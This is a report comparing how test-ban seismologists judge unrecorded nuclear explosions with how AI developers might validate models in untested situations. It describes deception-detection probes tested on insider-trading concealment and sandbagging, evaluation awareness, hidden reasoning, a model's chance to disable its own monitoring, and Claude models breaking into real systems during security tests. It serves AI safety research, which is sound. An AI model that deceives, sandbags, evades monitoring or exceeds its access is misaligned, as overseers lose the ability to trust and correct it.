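# Validating AI judgment on events absent from every training set: lessons from test-ban seismology

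## The problem of judging events no one has recorded

Developers usually test an AI system on examples held back from its training. For some of the situations that worry them most, they have no examples to hold back. In this report, a never-observed condition is a situation with no real example in the training data or the test data.

Seismologists who monitor nuclear test bans have faced the same problem since 1958. They have to judge whether a tremor came from an earthquake or an underground nuclear explosion, even in places where nobody has ever tested a nuclear device. They have since found ways to justify some confidence in these judgments, and a few may also work for AI.

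The developer's question takes two forms that are easy to confuse. An AI may have to classify an event of a kind never observed before, for instance by judging whether a seismogram (the trace that a seismometer draws) shows a nuclear test in a country that has never held one. Or an AI may have to act well during such an event. It might be running part of a power grid when the grid fails in a way no grid has failed before, or it might have a real chance to switch off its own monitoring. A wrong action, unlike a wrong classification, changes the event itself, and there may be no record of what the right action would have been.

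In the comparison with seismology, an AI that classifies events corresponds to the seismologist. When an AI has to act, its developers correspond to the seismologist, and the AI to the ground they are trying to interpret.

Examples can also be missing for different reasons. Some events are rare. *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter of a 1988 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, mentions industrial blasts above about half a kiloton that miners set off all at once instead of in a staggered series. A patient analyst will still collect some of these. Other events have not happened yet. Nobody could obtain a recording of a North Korean nuclear test until October 2006, when the first test made recordings available to everyone.

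Some events cannot be staged safely, because staging one would cause the harm that the test should help prevent. *Nuclear Explosions 1945-1998* (Bergkvist and Ferm, 2000) lists seven American nuclear explosions, under the name Vela Uniform, whose purpose was to learn how to detect, identify and locate nuclear explosions. A test ban rules out such explosions. A developer who wants to know what a model does with real control of a failing power grid is in a similar position.

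The remaining option is to rehearse. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an inspection in Namibia. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban treaty's organisation, described the exercise in an interview with the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). The planners wrote a scenario and laid physical evidence in the landscape. One team played the inspectors and others played the state under inspection. The exercise involved no explosion or nuclear material. Floyd justifies it by saying that nobody can foresee everything on paper, which is fair. It surely tests people and procedures, but it cannot show what signal a real explosion in Namibia would produce.

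### Why a test set does not help

An ordinary test set is a random share of the same collection that supplied the training examples. Statisticians call the source of that collection a distribution, and a score on the test set estimates how well the system will do on further examples from the same distribution. Let A be the never-observed condition and P(A) the share of the distribution that belongs to it. Then

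overall error = P(A) × (error inside A) + (1 − P(A)) × (error outside A).

If P(A) is zero, the first term is zero regardless of the error within A. Two classifiers that agree on every recorded kind of event and disagree completely about A will get the same score, and a larger test set will not distinguish them. Rare events have only a small effect on the score. If A makes up one example in 10,000, getting every such case wrong lowers accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point.

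*Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) uses about 200,000 waveforms from some 70,000 events in the American Pacific Northwest between 2002 and 2022. Earthquakes make up 90% of the labelled records, so a program that always answered "earthquake" would be right 90% of the time. The collection also contains more than 15,000 examples of explosions, but none can be a nuclear test, since only North Korea has tested nuclear weapons this century.

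The label "explosion" can cover very different events. *Deep Convolutional Autoencoders as Generic Feature Extractors in Seismological Applications* (2021) takes its explosion class from three field experiments with chemical charges in boreholes. The charges whose size the paper gives were equivalent to about five tons of TNT or less, and a modest nuclear test is hundreds of times larger. *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) is more relevant because "nuclear explosions" is one of its seven classes, but that class can hold only tests that someone recorded. A good score on it is evidence about similar tests, but we still wouldn't know how the same program would label the first test in a new region.

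Another defect of stored test cases is that they do not change in response to what an AI does, which matters when the AI has to act.

### Waves, magnitudes and yields

An underground disturbance sends out several kinds of wave. P waves arrive first and are compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. S waves are shear waves, which move the rock from side to side. Surface waves run along the top of the Earth and have much longer periods. Sandia National Laboratories' *Earthquake or underground explosion?* explains that explosions typically produce more P waves relative to S waves than earthquakes do.

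Explosions and earthquakes produce different seismic waves because the rock moves differently at the source. An explosion pushes outward on the walls of a cavity with fairly even pressure, and in the ideal case it sends out only P waves, equally strong in all directions. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. *Identifying Seismic Events* reports that this produces mostly S waves, with P waves at about 20% of the S-wave level and stronger in some directions than in others. Seismologists use such differences to build discriminants, which are measurements of a signal that take different values for explosions and earthquakes.

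Early theory held that explosions would generate hardly any Love waves, a kind of surface wave that shakes the ground horizontally, but in the early 1960s seismologists found that some explosions generated quite strong ones. After that, the same chapter reports, seismologists gave little weight to a discriminant based on theory alone until it had passed stringent tests on real recordings. That was sensible, but nobody can fully meet this standard for a place without recordings.

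Seismologists measure the size of an event by magnitudes such as the body-wave magnitude, mb, which comes from P waves with a period of about one second, and the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, which comes from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. Both scales are logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold difference in amplitude. An explosion's energy is its yield, measured in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of roughly 12 to 15 kilotons. As a rule of thumb, a one-kiloton underground test registers at about magnitude 4 when recorded at a great distance (An, Ovtchinnikov and colleagues, 2015, *A digital seismogram archive of nuclear explosion signals*).

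Bowers and Selby (2009), in *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, call a recording regional if the station lies within 1,700 km of the source, and teleseismic if it lies 3,000 to 10,000 km away. Good teleseismic stations can detect explosions down to about a kiloton, while regional stations can detect explosions of about ten tons, a hundred times smaller. Detecting small tests therefore depends on regional signals. These travel through the crust and uppermost mantle, which differ from one part of the world to another, so experience gained in Nevada may mislead analysts judging an event in Korea.

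Detecting a seismic event means establishing that something shook the ground, and where and when. Identifying what it was is harder. For distant signals, Bowers and Selby put the identification threshold about half a magnitude unit above the detection threshold. Lowering the threshold also quickly increases the number of events to identify. The world has about 7,000 earthquakes a year of mb 4 or more and over 60,000 of mb 3 or more, plus a few hundred mining explosions at the lower level. Smaller events also produce poorer signals, and smaller tests are easier to hide. Even when analysts are confident that an event was an explosion, they need radioactive particles or gases to prove it was nuclear, because seismic waves do not reliably distinguish a single chemical blast from a single nuclear one.

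### The treaty and its network

Experts first met to discuss test-ban monitoring in 1958, and concluded that a monitoring system could detect and identify nuclear explosions anywhere except underground. According to *Forensic seismology revisited* (Douglas, 2007), they made this exception because some earthquakes would always be impossible to tell from an explosion. Adequate methods took decades to develop, and governments finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty only in 1996.

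The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, of any size and for any purpose. It has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications (CTBTO, 2026), but it is still not in force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States, Russia and China.

The monitoring network already operates, although the treaty is not in force. It is planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and by 30 June 2025 the organisation had installed 301 of the stations and certified 292 (CTBTO, 2025). Of the planned stations, 170 are seismic. The others detect sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, or airborne radioactive material. All of them send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes the data and its own analysis on to the member states. On-site inspections, which the experts rehearsed in Namibia, can begin only when the treaty is in force.

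### How many tests, and where

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 2,056 nuclear tests since 1945, of which 1,528 took place underground. The underground tests are heavily clustered. Of the 1,522 in Bergkvist and Ferm's catalogue, which runs to 1998, nine in ten took place in just five areas. Good recordings exist for even fewer tests. One of the richest archives comes from Borovoye, a once-secret Soviet station in northern Kazakhstan that began digital recording in 1966, years before the practice became widespread in the West. It holds signals from 711 underground tests.

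| Test area | Underground tests to 1998 | Recorded digitally at Borovoye, 1966–1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada (American and British tests) | 828 | 293 |
| Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan | 340 | 228 |
| Mururoa and Fangataufa, French Polynesia | 147 | 68 |
| Novaya Zemlya, Russian Arctic | 39 | 31 |
| Lop Nor, China | 22 | 11 |
| Everywhere else | 146 | 80 |
| Total | 1,522 | 711 |

The 80 recordings from "everywhere else" are all of Soviet "peaceful" explosions, which engineers set off for civil purposes such as making gas reservoirs and surveying for minerals. The Soviet Union carried out these explosions at about a hundred places in widely varying rock, so they are the closest thing the field has to a broad sample. This is one reason Kazakh, Russian and American scientists spent more than twenty years rescuing the Borovoye tapes.

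The world now has several thousand high-quality seismic stations, but An and colleagues point out that most were installed too late to record a nuclear explosion. Rodd and Price, in *Dataset Release and Quality Control Review of Livermore Nevada Network (LNN) Recordings*, likewise say that the shortage of digital recordings from the peak years of testing hampers research.

Since the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, there have been ten tests. India and Pakistan each held two in May 1998, and North Korea held six between 2006 and 2017. Simultaneous explosions count as one test, so the five that Pakistan set off on 28 May 1998 count once. The list may grow. The United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, as Lederer (2026) recalls in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, and President Trump accused Russia and China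 of already testing, which both deny.

The recorded explosions are unrepresentative as well as few. Bowers and Selby quote a warning from Douglas that the recordings are "not some random sample from a population of possible signals". Most come from a handful of sites, so a statistical comparison between explosions and earthquakes may be unreliable. The people who fired those tests buried the device deep enough to keep the radioactivity in, but mostly gave little thought to whether anyone would notice the tremor, which would be a major concern for someone breaking a treaty. The explosion that matters most would therefore differ from the recorded ones in location and intent, and another thousand recordings from Nevada would not change that. There are already signs of such differences. Sandia National Laboratories reports that, before a recent series of American field experiments, scientists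 had noticed that some foreign tests looked more like earthquakes than previous nuclear explosions had.

An AI developer's records have the same defect. They cover only situations that users happened to bring or testers thought to set up, and a long run of good behaviour in those is weak evidence of how the AI will behave in other situations.

### What makes the comparison useful, and where it is weak

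Many fields have to reason about events without precedent. Seismology stands out because seismologists had to commit to verdicts on particular events before governments with opposing interests, and because actual nuclear tests occasionally showed whether they were right. Their mistakes are also on record, as with the Love waves. AI developers have had far less time to accumulate confirmed verdicts or documented mistakes.

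The obvious weakness of the comparison with seismology is that rock obeys fixed laws. A P wave travels through Korean granite by the same physics as through Nevadan granite. The ground's properties vary, but seismologists can learn a lot about them from local earthquakes before any explosion takes place. Nobody knows of a similar law connecting an AI system's behaviour in one situation to its behaviour in another, and the next version of the system may behave differently again. Unlike rock, an AI model may also recognise a test and act accordingly, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

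The objection is stronger when the question is how an AI will act than when it is how well an AI classifies events in the outside world. Seismologists do face an opponent who responds to them, a state that wants to hide a test, but the signal from that test still has to travel through rock the state does not control. Events that an AI classifies in the outside world similarly have their own regularities, and the doubt is whether the AI has learned these or only patterns peculiar to its training set. When the question is how an AI will act, the system being tested may itself respond to the test, and developers have no equivalent of the rock between them and the system.

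## Choosing a measurement that should hold in the unseen case

A seismologist who has no recording of a nuclear test in some country still has to decide what to measure there. Many quantities separate explosions from earthquakes in Nevada. To trust one of them in Korea, the seismologist needs a reason to think the difference comes from explosions in general and not from something peculiar to Nevada.

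Seismologists mostly rely on three discriminants: the depth of the source, the comparison of mb with Ms, and the ratio of P waves to S waves at high frequency. The reasons behind them vary widely in quality.

### Depth

Depth is the simplest measurement to justify, because drilling can only go so deep. Almost nobody has drilled deeper than 10 km, and the few exceptions are famous and would be hard to hide. *Identifying Seismic Events* puts the deepest underground nuclear explosion at about 2.5 km, while earthquakes occur as deep as 700 km. An event that certainly happened 30 km down was therefore an earthquake, and analysts can conclude this in any country and any type of rock without a recording of a nuclear test there.

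Measuring the depth is the hard part. Analysts work it out together with the place and time of the event, using the times at which P waves arrive at four or more stations. But P waves from a deep event reach distant stations at almost the same times as those from a shallow event that began slightly earlier. Echoes give better evidence of depth. Some of the energy travels up from the source, bounces off the surface and reaches the distant stations after the direct P wave. Analysts can calculate the depth from the delay between the two, but they have found these echoes harder to pick out routinely than they expected.

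The treaty organisation's centre in Vienna therefore requires a wide margin. Bowers and Selby describe its experimental rule, which sets an event aside as natural only if there is 97.5% confidence that it was deeper than 10 km. The rule also adds an allowance, such as 20 km, for errors in the centre's models of the Earth. Only about 15% of the events in the centre's reviewed bulletin were deep enough to pass.

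Depth can rule out a bomb but not confirm one, because a shallow event may also be a mining blast or one of the many shallow earthquakes. A short-period surface wave called Rg shows that a source lay within about 3 km of the surface, but it fades so quickly that stations more than 150 km away rarely record it.

### mb against Ms

In the 1960s seismologists noticed in recordings that explosions usually produced weaker surface waves than earthquakes with P waves of the same size. The explanations came later. To compare the waves, analysts calculate two magnitudes, mb from the P waves and Ms from Rayleigh waves, surface waves that move the ground up and down and back and forth. They correct each station's reading for distance, average over the network, and plot the event's two magnitudes against each other.

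India announced, for example, that on 11 May 1998 it had fired three devices at once, with yields of 43 kilotons, 12 kilotons and less than one kiloton. The prototype of the Vienna centre measured an mb of 5.0 but reported no Ms. An American earthquake bulletin listed Rayleigh waves for the event, but they came from a different disturbance and misled several authors. Seismologists later found the right waves and calculated an Ms of 3.32.

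The Vienna centre's experimental screening rule used the line

Ms = 1.25 × mb − 2.2.

Events well above the line count as earthquakes. For an mb of 5.0, the line is at 1.25 × 5.0 − 2.2 = 4.05, so the Indian test was 0.73 units below it. Because the scale is logarithmic, the test's surface waves had less than a fifth of the amplitude (1/10^0.73) of those from an event on the line. The rule would have correctly treated the test as a possible explosion. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was much smaller and raised doubts about whether the line is in the right place for events of that size.

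Stevens and Day (1985), in *Physical basis of mb:Ms and variable magnitude methods for earthquake/explosion discrimination*, used computer models of both kinds of source to separate the reasons the mb:Ms comparison works. One is the size of the source. An earthquake breaks a large area of fault, an explosion acts on a small volume, and larger sources produce longer waves. This accounts for about half a magnitude unit of the separation between large events, though in the models it disappears below an mb of 4.5. Another is that an explosion pushes outward, while an earthquake slides rock along a fault. This adds about 0.35 units on average, but it also scatters the earthquakes by half a unit either way.

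Stevens and Day found that the rock around the source also affects the ratio of surface-wave to body-wave amplitude. The ratio varies roughly as the square root of ρα³, where ρ is the rock's density and α is the speed of P waves in it. At the same density, rock that carries P waves twice as fast would make the ratio about 2.8 times as large. Finally, the echo from the surface can interfere with the direct P wave, which helps identify large, deeply buried explosions but may hide small, shallow ones.

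An explosion pushes outward in every country, so the part of the separation caused by that push should hold anywhere. The part caused by the rock around the device may not, because rock varies from place to place and the state that buries the device chooses which rock to use.

Some earthquakes also look like explosions. When one block of rock rides up over another on a fault that slopes at about 45 degrees, the first P-wave motion is upward at every distant station, just as it is for an explosion. If the earthquake is shallow, its echo can strengthen the P wave and raise mb, and its Rayleigh waves may nearly vanish at certain periods, which lowers Ms. Such an earthquake, with an mb of 4.3, occurred near China's nuclear test site at Lop Nor on 13 March 2003. It was only about 6 km deep, too shallow for its depth to rule out an explosion. Twelve stations gave an Ms of 3.63, about 0.45 above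 the line, which indicated an earthquake, and detailed modelling of the surface waves confirmed that it was one.

The surface waves from a small explosion may be too weak for any distant station to record. A larger earthquake elsewhere can also mask them, as happened with Pakistan's test of 30 May 1998, half an hour after an earthquake in Afghanistan.

### Surface waves of the wrong polarity

India's test fell on the correct side of the line, but at every station where seismologists could see its Rayleigh waves, the first swing was the reverse of what a simple explosion should produce. Such an explosion pushes outward, which determines whether these surface waves begin with an upward or a downward swing.

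There had been other such cases before India's. Bowers and Selby cite a study of 71 explosions at the Shagan River site in eastern Kazakhstan, of which four had reversed Rayleigh waves in all directions and three more had mostly reversed ones. The usual explanation is tectonic release. The blast releases some of the stress already in the surrounding rock, which produces something like a small earthquake on top of the explosion. The surface waves from this release interfere with the explosion's own, and if they are larger, the combined wave is reversed.

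If an explosion can set off earthquake-like surface waves stronger than its own, it is unclear why comparing mb with Ms should work for an explosion of any size. An older argument held that the effect averages out over stations in all directions, but that argument assumed the released stress makes the rock slip sideways, which does not seem to be what happened at Shagan River or in India. The explosions with anomalous surface waves that seismologists have studied still separate from earthquakes on the plot. Bowers and Selby nevertheless conclude that nobody understands how underground explosions generate surface waves, and that this affects where the rule can be applied.

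### The P/S ratio

The P/S ratio is the amplitude of an event's P waves divided by that of its S waves, and it should be higher for explosions. It is most useful for small events, whose surface waves may be too weak to give an Ms. The Vienna centre's experimental procedure uses stations roughly 330 to 1,900 km away. It keeps only the part of the signal between 6 and 8 Hz (vibrations per second), then divides the amplitude of the P wave that runs along the top of the mantle by that of the larger of two later S waves.

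Seismologists chose the frequency from experience. Under the earliest models, explosions should have had much higher P/S ratios than earthquakes at all body-wave frequencies. In *Empirical Observations of Earthquake-Explosion Discrimination Using P/S Ratios*, Walter, Matzel and colleagues (2007) examined pairs of earthquakes and explosions that occurred close together and were recorded by the same stations, so both signals had crossed much the same rock. The pairs came from Nevada, Lop Nor, Novaya Zemlya, Semipalatinsk, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The ratio separated explosions from earthquakes rather poorly at about 1 Hz, but fairly well at frequencies above about 3 Hz.

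In the same comparison, the P/S ratios of India's 1998 test and North Korea's 2006 test behaved similarly, even though India's involved strong tectonic release and North Korea's very little. Walter and colleagues had only limited regional data for these events, but the result suggests that whatever disturbs the surface waves has little effect on the high-frequency P/S ratio.

An ideal explosion would produce no S waves, but real ones do, and seismologists have proposed several sources. P waves may turn into S waves at the surface above the explosion, or surface waves may scatter into S waves. The blast may also produce S waves by cracking the surrounding rock, or by lifting the layers above it, which then fall back in a process called spall.

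In 2006 the seismologist Mark Fisk offered a conjecture about these S waves that avoids having to settle their origin first. It concerns the corner frequency, the frequency above which the waves from a source begin to weaken rapidly. Fisk proposed that, for explosions in hard rock, the S waves have the same kind of spectrum as the P waves but a lower corner frequency:

S-wave corner frequency = P-wave corner frequency × (S-wave speed ÷ P-wave speed).

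In hard rock, P waves travel about 1.7 times as fast as S waves. If an explosion's P waves have a corner frequency, above which they weaken, of 5 Hz, its S waves have one of about 2.9 Hz. Well below 2.9 Hz, neither has begun to weaken and the P/S ratio is steady. Between the two corners, the S waves weaken while the P waves mostly stay strong, so the ratio climbs. Far above 5 Hz, both weaken at the same rate. If amplitude there falls with the square of frequency, as in the standard explosion model, the ratio settles at about three times (1.7²) its low-frequency value.

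Combined with standard earthquake models, Fisk's conjecture seems to explain why the P/S ratio works above about 2 Hz and not below. *Next-Generation MDAC Discrimination Procedure Using Multi-Dimensional Spectral Analyses* (2007) describes how Fisk used the difference in corner frequencies to account for results near Lop Nor, Semipalatinsk and Novaya Zemlya. The conjecture also counts against some proposed origins of the S waves. If most S waves were converted P waves, the two should share a corner frequency. Spall should depend on the device's depth and whether it sits in a shaft or a tunnel, but Fisk's relation appeared to hold regardless.

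The right frequency to measure depends on the explosion. The ratio should be reliable only at around the P-wave corner frequency and above, and smaller explosions have higher corner frequencies. In the same rock and at the same depth, cutting the yield to an eighth roughly doubles the corner frequency. An analyst who learned from large tests that 6 Hz is high enough could find it too low for a small one.

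The P/S ratio also has more ordinary weaknesses. It depends heavily on the region, so analysts apply local corrections. It can also vary widely between neighbouring instruments. P-wave amplitudes from a single event differed by a factor of 20 across one network in Kyrgyzstan. *Seismic discrimination of controlled explosions and earthquakes near Mount St. Helens* describes the ratio as effective for events of magnitude 4 or more at distances of at least 200 km, and less certain for smaller, closer events. *Investigating the Effectiveness of P/S Amplitude Ratios for Local Distance Event Discrimination* found that results for chemical explosions in Nevada were highly variable at single nearby stations at every frequency, but that averaging over the network helped above 6 Hz.

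Software can also measure the wrong thing. An automated system once made the ratio appear to fail for Pakistan's test of 28 May 1998, because it had paired the test's S waves with the P waves of an earthquake.

### Looking for a discriminant inside an AI model

Suppose a developer wants a discriminant for deception, meaning a number that is high when a language model is deceiving someone and low when it is honest. The discriminant also has to stay reliable in a situation nobody has tested. The model's answers are a poor basis for it, because a successful lie reads like an honest answer.

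For a while, AI developers had a limit similar to the one on drilling depth. A model that could solve hard problems only by writing out its reasoning could hardly carry out a complicated plan without leaving readable traces in the text. That limit is weakening, as the depth limit would if crews could drill several kilometres deeper every year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

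Researchers have therefore turned to the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers find the weights from examples they have labelled as honest or deceptive.

Researchers often grade a deception probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has 0.5. A probe with an AUROC of 0.7 ranks three in ten such pairs in the wrong order.

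In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on one kind of deception and tested it on others. They used a fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and four datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The training examples came from role-plays in which a character may have a reason to deceive. In two of the test sets, the model plays a trader who has acted on inside information and either conceals this in a report or denies it when asked. In the third, Sandbagging, the model deliberately does worse than it can. Another AI model, GPT-4o, labelled the replies, and Yoo and Skapars dropped the ambiguous ones.

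| Test set | AUROC of the probe trained on role-plays | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, denial when asked | 0.874 | 13% |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 29% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 39% |

Probes that Yoo and Skapars trained directly on the test situations scored much higher, about 0.94 to 0.95 on the insider-trading sets and 0.87 on sandbagging. So the activations contained the information, but the probe trained on role-plays had picked up the wrong part of it.

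To find the right part of the activations, they split them into 100 components, each a direction along which the activations vary. They then searched for the components on which a probe trained on role-plays would do best in the new situation. Between 8 and 15 components were enough to raise the AUROC to 0.93 on insider-trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging. The components that the original probe had weighted most heavily did not help, so doing well on the training examples was a bad guide to what would transfer.

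The search needed labelled examples of the new situation, which a developer doesn't have if the situation has never been observed. Yoo and Skapars therefore also tried a method closer to a seismologist's reasoning. They had a language model compare the examples that activated each component most and least, describe the difference, and judge whether it was likely to carry over to other kinds of deception. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Selecting components this way worked better than selecting them by fit, but it helped least in the situation most unlike the training examples.

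Other recent probes show the same unevenness. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores at or near 1 on the kind of data used for training. Most probes still scored above 0.95 on one new dataset, but the best scored only 0.706 on the role-plays. The paper suggests this is because the honest and deceptive answers in the training data and the easier test set were identical word for word, with only the instructions before them differing, whereas in the role-plays the answers themselves differed. A probe could do well on the easier set by detecting an instruction to deceive. An earlier probe on a much larger model scored 0.964 on the same role-plays, so model size may matter as well.

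Perfect transfer can mislead too. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that was trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested on the other two, with 12 facts in each subject. It scored 1.000 in every test, but all the prompts followed one template, so the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template. Switching from capital cities to chemical symbols is a small change, similar to applying a seismic discriminant from one Nevada valley in the next valley over.

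Deception may not be a single thing that one probe can measure. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the best universal probe improved the score by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues advise organisations to decide which type of deception they fear and use a probe that matches it. That is sensible for a familiar threat, but nobody knows which probe matches a condition that has never been observed.

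### How far developers can rely on such tools

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, long aimed to break a network into understandable parts and explain how they work together. This goal was more ambitious than reading a few numbers off a model, and achieving it would have come close to having a source model in seismology, the physical account of how an explosion or earthquake generates its waves. Lindsey writes that the team has shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers increasingly need interpretability tools to understand misbehaviour and catch it as it happens. Another is the concern that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of its thinking. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar change of direction at Google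 DeepMind.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer tools, which translates activations into text. One copy of a model learns to describe a set of activations in words, and another learns to rebuild the activations from that description. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the information. The training does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases where the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it.

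Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This assessment comes from the people who build the tools, so it is a useful upper limit on how much weight to give the tools in a situation nobody has seen.

The fuller explanation may still be possible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. With some ordinary improvements to an image model's design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, researchers would still have to use their understanding of the parts to predict how the whole model behaves on an input unlike any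 before.

An alternative is to start from the cause of the behaviour by asking what training rewarded. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It blames motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as failures of operational security. It also argues that lasting progress requires understanding how misalignment arises. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks might plausibly produce both the motivated reasoning and the willingness to do harm.

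As a source model this is still very rough. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier documents, so it had some idea of what could go wrong, but knowing that a tendency exists is not enough to predict when it will prevail. Lindsey also notes that alignment training often generalises poorly, so rewarding good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another. An account of training would be much more useful if researchers could use it to predict correctly the conditions under which a model will break a rule.

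### Does a measure need an explanation?

A critic could say that none of this has the kind of support that wave physics gives seismology. No known law requires a model to have the same internal activity when it hides an illegal trade as when it plays a lying character, so a probe that detects both may do so by luck.

Seismologists used measures that worked before anyone could explain them. They were comparing mb with Ms in the 1960s and still could not account for India's surface waves decades later. They adopted the P/S ratio without agreeing on where an explosion's S waves come from. Explosions generally produce more high-frequency energy than earthquakes, but *Identifying Seismic Events* reports that in the western United States, small earthquakes typically had more energy at 6 to 8 Hz than small Nevada explosions of similar magnitude. Seismologists found this in the data and had no theory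 for it at the time.

The reply is fair, but it proves less than AI developers might hope. The Nevada discriminant runs against the general pattern and may be due to the local rock, so nobody should apply it to Korea without an explanation for why it works. Seismologists trusted the P/S ratio more because it worked at test sites on several kinds of terrain, and with both strong and weak tectonic release. They had real nuclear explosions that differed in the respects they were worried about.

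AI researchers often have only stand-ins for the behavior they want to detect. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for instance, counts a reply as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it then gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. This makes the labels dependable, but every lie in that training set was one the model had been told to tell, while developers worry most about the lies it tells unprompted.

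Even a partial theory helped seismologists anticipate how the ratio would behave on events they had not seen, and the probes have no such theory. The early models correctly predicted that explosions should have the higher ratio, although they were wrong about which frequencies would work. Fisk's conjecture, whether or not it is correct, identifies conditions under which the ratio should fail, so an analyst can be wary of relying on the ratio for small explosions before seeing one. Yoo and Skapars learned that their probe was bad at detecting sandbagging only by testing it on labelled sandbagging.

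Seismologists also guard against error by combining measures that fail for different reasons. Pakistan's test of 28 May 1998 had an mb of 4.9 and an Ms of 3.44, which put it between the explosions and earthquakes previously recorded in Eurasia. With those magnitudes, it could have been a deep earthquake. But stations in Australia, Antarctica and the United States recorded simple P waves that were inconsistent with an earthquake at a depth of 5 km or more. For a shallow event, those magnitudes were suspicious.

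Several deception probes trained on the same role-plays could all have learned the same accidental pattern in the data, so using them together would not protect a developer from that error. The developer would do better to pair a probe with a measure that needs no labelled lies, such as a translation of the model's activations or a firm limit on what the model is able to do.

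## Simulating the event that is missing

Once seismologists have chosen what to measure, they can calculate the shaking that a nuclear explosion should produce in a country where none has been tested. The computed record is called a synthetic seismogram.

### Building a synthetic record

The calculation follows the waves from the explosion to the seismometer. A source model gives the strength of the waves leaving the explosion at each frequency. The analyst reduces that strength to account for losses along the path, adjusts for the ground under the station and the response of the seismometer, and then adds noise, ideally from a real recording at that station.

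Leaving aside the instrument and the noise, Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2010), in *Isolating Source Information in mb and Ms with Model-Based Corrections*, write the result as a product:

amplitude = source × spreading × site × attenuation.

Spreading weakens a wave as its energy covers a wider area, and it affects all frequencies equally. Attenuation is the loss of energy to the rock along the way, and it is greatest at high frequencies. The site term is the effect of the ground beneath the station.

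A standard formula for attenuation multiplies the amplitude by e^(−πft/Q), where f is the frequency, t is the travel time in seconds and Q is a number that is higher for rock that absorbs less. Suppose a wave travels for 100 seconds through rock with a Q of 1,000, but the analyst uses 500. At 1 Hz the calculated amplitude will be about a quarter too low. At 6 Hz it will be too low by a factor of more than six, which could ruin a P/S ratio unless the errors for the two waves cancel. Analysts can estimate Q from local earthquakes, but the source term has to come from theory and from explosions elsewhere.

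The usual source model for an explosion is the one Mueller and Murphy published in 1971. Close to the device, the explosion vaporises, crushes and cracks the rock, and these processes are very hard to calculate. Mueller and Murphy started further out, at the radius where the rock flexes without breaking. They replaced everything inside that radius with a sphere and applied a pressure to its surface that jumps to a peak and then drops to a lower, steady level. This is enough to calculate the outgoing P waves and their corner frequency, above which they weaken.

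The model's inputs are the yield, the depth and the properties of the rock. A larger yield makes the sphere larger, which strengthens the waves and lowers the corner frequency. At greater depth, the weight of the rock above keeps the sphere smaller, which raises the corner frequency.

A monitor would not know any of these inputs exactly. Analysts normally estimate yield from mb, but the conversion depends on the depth and the rock. Testers who want to contain the radioactivity have to dig to a minimum depth, but they can dig deeper. An American rule of thumb put the minimum at about 120 m times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, or some 260 m for ten kilotons. Geological maps narrow down the type of rock, though they may be a poor guide to the rock around a particular tunnel. In the recording, a large, deep explosion can resemble a smaller, shallower one.

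The model reproduced the short-period recordings of three American explosions under Amchitka Island in Alaska, which an older model by Norman Haskell had failed to do. But the smallest of those explosions yielded about 80 kilotons. Explosions in weak rock in Nevada had lower corner frequencies than the model predicts, and their high frequencies faded faster. The model is therefore known to be unreliable for simulating small tests in weak rock.

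### What simulations predicted for small explosions

In *Physical basis of mb:Ms and variable magnitude methods for earthquake/explosion discrimination*, Stevens and Day described simulations that had a worrying result for small tests. They simulated six earthquakes in three dimensions by dividing the rock into a grid and calculating how each part moved. They compared these with eight models of explosions in different materials, half based on recordings and half on calculation.

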